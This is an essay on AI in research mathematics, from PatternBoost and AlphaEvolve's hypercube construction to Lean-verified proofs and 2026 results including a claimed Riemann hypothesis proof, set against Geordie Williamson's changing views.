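Wagner's network becomes hard to train when describing an object takes more than a few hundred choices. In *PatternBoost*, Charton, Ellenberg, Wagner and Williamson (2024) replaced it with a transformer and combined this with ordinary local search. Local search first improves many objects by small changes. The transformer then trains on the best ones and generates similar objects, which become starting points for the next round of local search.

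The team illustrated this with graphs on 20 vertices that contain no triangle. The maximum is 100 edges, reached by splitting the vertices into two groups of ten and joining each vertex to every vertex in the other group. Local search alone typically reached about 66 edges. In 40,000 attempts, it reached 99 twice and never 100. The team then trained a small transformer on the best quarter of these graphs and sampled 100,000 sequences from it, of which 37,000 were valid graphs. Local search starting from these graphs reached 100 edges 46 times. Neither part of the method does this well alone. Without local search, the best graph after fifty rounds had only 48 edges.

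PatternBoost also refuted a conjecture that had been open for 30 years. In a six-dimensional hypercube, any two vertices are at most six steps apart. The conjecture implied that preserving this property requires at least 82 of the 192 edges, but PatternBoost found a way to do it with 81. On another problem, about matrices of zeros and ones, the team spent two weeks writing a specialised search, which beat PatternBoost by about 2%.

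The team wanted a tool that mathematicians could use without much knowledge of machine learning or access to industrial computing power. Transformers needed less tuning than the team had feared, but their performance still depended on how the data was represented. In one graph problem, about a third of the transformer's outputs were invalid, and adding a comma after each row of the adjacency matrix cut this to between 5% and 10%.

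### From searching objects to searching programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for a program that constructs the object rather than for the object itself. It runs many short programs, scores their outputs, shows the best programs to an LLM and asks for similar but better ones. It then repeats the process with the new programs. AlphaEvolve is DeepMind's successor to FunSearch.

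Unlike a list of edges, a program can work for every size n, and a person can read it. These methods rely on the large models that Williamson's essay left out, but the LLM does not have to reason correctly, because a fixed program scores every result.

### The hypercube theorem

Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, used both systems to study how large a Bruhat interval can be if it is a hypercube, a question close to Williamson's earlier work. The paper credits Wagner with "essential contributions" but, for technical reasons, does not list him as an author. Large hypercubes are much rarer than small ones. Among permutations of seven numbers, about 93% of intervals of length 3 are hypercubes, but only 64 of the 313,063 intervals of length 9 are, and none of length 10.

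The team asked for two permutations with a large *d*-invariant, rather than for hypercubes directly. The *d*-invariant is the number *g* in the formula for the coefficient of q described earlier, and for a hypercube it equals the dimension. By hand they could reach a value of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and they wanted to know whether these values were the best possible.

FunSearch found programs with values close to these within half an hour, and the experiments cost about $10. The team then moved to AlphaEvolve. In the prompt, they gave the known values, asked for a general construction and ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" They scored each program by its average result over every n from 10 to 50, to favour programs that work for many sizes. After several hours the values still grew like 2n. They left the system running overnight, and by morning it had a program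 whose values grew faster than any multiple of n. The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, and its LLM use would have cost about $70 at public prices.

The program was long, and much of its code did nothing useful. The team noticed that the program's value α(n) satisfied α(2n) = 2α(n) + n, which gives α(n) = (n/2) log₂ n when n is a power of 2. Ellenberg then saw a simple description of the two permutations for these n. If the positions are numbered from 0 and written in binary, the lower permutation reverses the digits of each position, so for n = 8 it is (0,4,2,6,1,5,3,7). The upper permutation is the same list backwards.

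With n = 4 and the numbers 1 to 4, the interval runs from 1324 to 4231. In 1324, the first two entries are increasing, the last two are increasing, 1 comes before 2, and 3 comes before 4. In 4231, all four of these orders are reversed. Reversing any one of them leaves the others unchanged, so there are 2⁴ = 16 permutations, which are the vertices of a four-dimensional hypercube.

In the general proof, a permutation is represented by n dots on an n × n grid. The permutations in the interval are the "dyadically well-distributed" ones, meaning that every way of cutting the grid into n equal rectangles with power-of-2 sides leaves exactly one dot in each. A rectangle of twice the area contains two dots, which either rise or fall from left to right. There are (n/2) log₂ n of these larger rectangles, and one can switch the direction in each independently.

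The theorem is that, when n is a power of 2, these permutations form a Bruhat interval that is a hypercube of dimension (n/2) log₂ n. "Size" here means dimension, and the interval contains 2^((n/2) log₂ n) permutations. Since there are only n! permutations, no hypercube can have dimension above n log₂ n, so the new one has at least half the largest possible dimension.

The pattern is hard to see in small cases. For n = 4 and n = 8, the new formula gives 4 and 12, the same as 2n − 4. The two formulas first differ at n = 16, where the values are 32 and 28, and for n = 1,024 they are 5,120 and 2,044. The team had found the pair for n = 8 by hand without noticing the binary pattern. Researchers in numerical integration already used sets of points with the same distribution property, but nobody had noticed that they form a Bruhat interval.

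Elek (2026) has since given another proof in *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words*. Five swaps of neighbouring positions turn 1234 into 4231: 1–2, 3–4, 2–3, 1–2 and 3–4. The middle swap alone is the only selection from this sequence that produces 1324. Keeping it and including or omitting each of the other four gives the 16 permutations. Elek proved that any interval with such a sequence is a hypercube, and that all the new hypercubes have one.

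In his slides for *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (2026), Williamson called the experience "unusual". He wrote that AlphaEvolve typically does a reasonable job for a fixed n, and that this was the only case he knew of where it gave a solution for general n. Ellenberg and colleagues likewise report that researchers had used AlphaEvolve in dozens of cases to match or slightly improve the best known examples. But they cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 paper by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, for other solutions that extended to infinitely many cases. The hypercube result may therefore be less unusual than Williamson suggested.

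### Who can use these tools

By April 2026 Williamson was much more positive about the tools than he had been in the essay. In the abstract for *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI* (2026), he called AlphaEvolve-style systems and coding agents, which are LLMs that write and run code, a "genuine paradigm shift". They had made it much easier to run experiments and visualise data. Thomas (2026) reports in *Enter the centaur* that about 80% of Williamson's research now involved AI in some way. But he thought coding agents mainly helped people who already had some idea of what they were doing: "I don't think they are useful for people who can't already code."

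This is an impression from experience, but the hypercube project supports it. Some early AlphaEvolve programs produced the right permutations when n was a power of 2, but the system discarded them because they did badly for other n. The team realised afterwards that a better score would have kept them. The largest possible *d*-invariant never falls as n grows, so a good result for n = 16 could also have counted for n = 17 and above. AlphaEvolve found the permutations again another way, but a user who could not read the code or question the score would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

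Access is another obstacle. The LLM use was cheap, but the team had to run AlphaEvolve inside DeepMind because it was not yet public. Williamson warned that unequal access to models and computing power threatens "the fundamental democracy of mathematics". The tools in this section are now useful to a mathematician who can program, has access to a good model and has a problem whose candidate solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. They offer much less for the many problems in pure mathematics that have no such score.

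## Language models and proof, which the essay left out

Wagner's method and AlphaEvolve both need a program that can score each candidate. Most open problems in pure mathematics require a proof, and nobody knows how to score an incomplete one. A proof assistant can check whether a complete proof is correct, and starting in 2024, LLMs became good at writing proofs for these assistants. They also began to prove new theorems in ordinary mathematical prose. So most of the progress since 2023 came from the models that Williamson had set aside. Two statements in his essay still apply to them. He predicted that LLMs and proof assistants would probably soon work well together, and he described reasoning as an unsolved problem.

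### Writing proofs that a computer can check

Most of this work uses the proof assistant Lean. A Lean proof starts from a goal and a list of assumptions, and each command simplifies the goal or proves it. An LLM writes some commands and Lean checks them. If a command fails, Lean returns an error message with the remaining goal, and the LLM uses the message to try again.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model starts with a = 2k and b = 2m and must find a whole number c with a + b = 2c. If it tries c = km, the goal becomes 2k + 2m = 2km, which is false in general, so the proof fails. If it then tries c = k + m, a standard command for algebraic identities finishes the proof. The wrong guess uses only a little computing time, so a model that fails a thousand times can still be useful if Lean accepts its next attempt. The accepted proofs can also serve as training examples.

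Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this loop to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system then solved four of the six, scoring one point short of gold. According to Lean's project history, *Nature* published a paper on the work in November 2025. By May 2026 the same kind of loop was settling open questions. The Brief (2026) describes an agent that solved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem.

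Other teams used LLMs to formalise theorems that people had already proved. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, but nobody had put all of it into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic published the first complete formal version in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

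In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the formal proof in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Williamson's forecast therefore came true within about three and a half years, which fairly counts as "in the near future". The two formalisations are more limited evidence about reasoning, because people had already found the main arguments. The agents still had to fill every gap and correct the slips, which is slow, deliberate work and the opposite of what Williamson thought deep learning did best.

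### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

His other statement called mathematics a litmus test for AI because it depends so heavily on reasoning. The main results since then are:

- **July 2025:** Several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, though Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.
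- **May 2026:** An AI system disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which dates from 1946.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumours about the proof's origins, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.
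- **October 2026:** OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems.
- **November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the LLM Claude.

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. A 3 × 3 grid with spacing 1 has 12 such pairs, and a k × k grid has 2k(k − 1), a little under 2n. Erdős found arrangements that eventually beat every fixed multiple of n, but he conjectured that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires arrangements that reach n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many n. A computer can check Wagner's 19-vertex tree directly, but no finite calculation can check infinitely many arrangements one by one, so the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture needed a proof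 as well as a good guess. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites this counterexample as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced the ten results of August and formalised its arguments. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the cost at under $2,000 per problem at list prices. He notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

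For the October release, we can at least estimate a success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, all of which mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of everything the model tried. The model solved special cases in another 27% of the 372.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

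That last check matters because Lean can certify only the statement someone typed in, and a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard conjecture into an easy theorem. The Riemann hypothesis shows how mathematicians can deal with this. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and it implies a very tight bound on the error in a simple estimate of the count of primes. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. He wrote in the accompanying statement, which Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, that he had found it "working with Claude".

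The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
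4. Several separate programs checked the proof file. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. So models had also become useful for finding problems in informal proofs.

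By Williamson's own litmus test, reasoning in mathematics is no longer a central unsolved problem. It was reasonable to call it one when he wrote the essay. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

### Intuition and proof

In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the change was hard to measure. Preprint submissions had doubled in some areas in under a year, but submission counts don't measure the papers' value. In December, djbinder instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Mentions are only a rough guide to a problem's depth, but a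 jump this large does not depend on the details of the ranking.

The same analysis is relevant to Williamson's thesis that deep learning helps most with intuition. If models were mainly good at guessing where to look, we would expect many of their results to be counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372), though the two samples probably overlap.

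The thesis fits the small networks of 2021–23, which provided hints while people wrote the proofs. It does not fit the LLMs of 2026, which produce proofs as well as doing the intuitive part of the work. For LLMs, the distinction between intuition and proof no longer separates what AI does well from what it does badly. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), likes to replace a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He had used this trick in a paper on curvature. OpenAI's model drew on that paper and a sequel to use the trick on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Recognising that a known idea fits a distant problem is a good example of what mathematicians usually mean by intuition.

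### What Williamson said in 2026

Williamson's view of the tools changed before most of these results appeared. At the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Washington in January 2026, he said that automated proof "remains a major challenge". He dated the first effects of LLMs on research mathematics to 2025 and ended by calling AI for mathematics "very much in its infancy". This was more cautious than the Olympiad gold medals might suggest, but the famous open problems were still unsolved at the time.

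The "paradigm shift" in the abstract for Williamson's talk of 1 April referred to tools for experiments, not models that find proofs. In an article published on 23 July, Thomas quotes Williamson on the "centaur phase", in which the strongest results come from "a collaboration between human and machine". Thomas does not date the talk in which Williamson said this, but it was almost certainly the one of 1 April, since both were online talks on the same subject at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. That would put the remark about six weeks before the run of results that began in mid-May.

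His wording was still cautious in 2026. In the abstract of *AI and Humanity's Longest Conversation*, a seminar he gave in Sydney on 25 June, he describes "the first signs" of AI helping to produce research-level mathematics. He calls this another shock to the subject, after the crisis over its foundations in the early 20th century and the first computer-assisted proofs, and asks whether AI will help or hinder mathematicians' understanding.

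On 26 July he gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, *AI and Humanity's Long Conversation* (2026). Its published summary credits AI tools with helping to generate "new conjectures, proofs, and deeper insights". That list includes proofs, whereas in 2023 he had emphasized the intuitive parts of mathematics. The abstract for his lecture in Imperial College London's *Frontiers in Natural Sciences* (2026) series keeps the phrase about first signs.

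### Testing the centaur claim

The Riemann proof is the best evidence for Williamson's claim that people and machines do best together. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Still, one success cannot show that the human guidance was necessary.

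OpenAI's October results count against the claim. The company says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One of the manuscripts presents a proof of combinatorial invariance, the conjecture for which Williamson's team had used a neural network for hints. People still chose the problems, and only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. But if OpenAI's description is right, people contributed little to most of these results.

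A modest version of the claim still holds, since the most famous result in late 2026 came from an expert and a model together. The stronger version, that the best results generally need both, was already doubtful by October. Williamson did call it a phase, which implies that it could end.

Williamson also addressed the fear that AI would one day prove or disprove anything put to it. In the talk that Thomas reports, he said that a good question or the right definition often matters as much as a proof. The results of 2026 barely test this claim, because nearly all of them answer questions that people had already asked. The claim is therefore a good reason not to equate solving famous problems with doing mathematics, but a weaker reason to think that only people will do the remaining work. Williamson also stressed what the mathematician Terence Tao calls the post-rigour stage, in which experts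 work by analogy and make mistakes. Thomas describes this kind of reasoning as very human, but Sauer's example suggests that models can do some of it.

A proof may also leave the work of understanding undone. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Williamson asked in June whether AI would help or hinder understanding, and his question has some force here because mathematicians accepted the result before anyone could explain it to them.

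### Who has the models

Williamson's warning in April about unequal access to models and computing power looks stronger after these results. The models behind OpenAI's October manuscripts and the Riemann proof were both internal, so outside mathematicians could not use them. This lack of access was the main obstacle for those results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of an October result at between $100 and $1,000, which many university departments could afford.

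In January, Williamson had also noted that industrial AI laboratories are "not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity", and that mathematicians had no settled customs for acknowledging AI or documenting the resources it used. Other mathematicians have since raised broader concerns. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that in September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency". According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Ben Green of Oxford later opened a meeting at the Society by saying that a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat".
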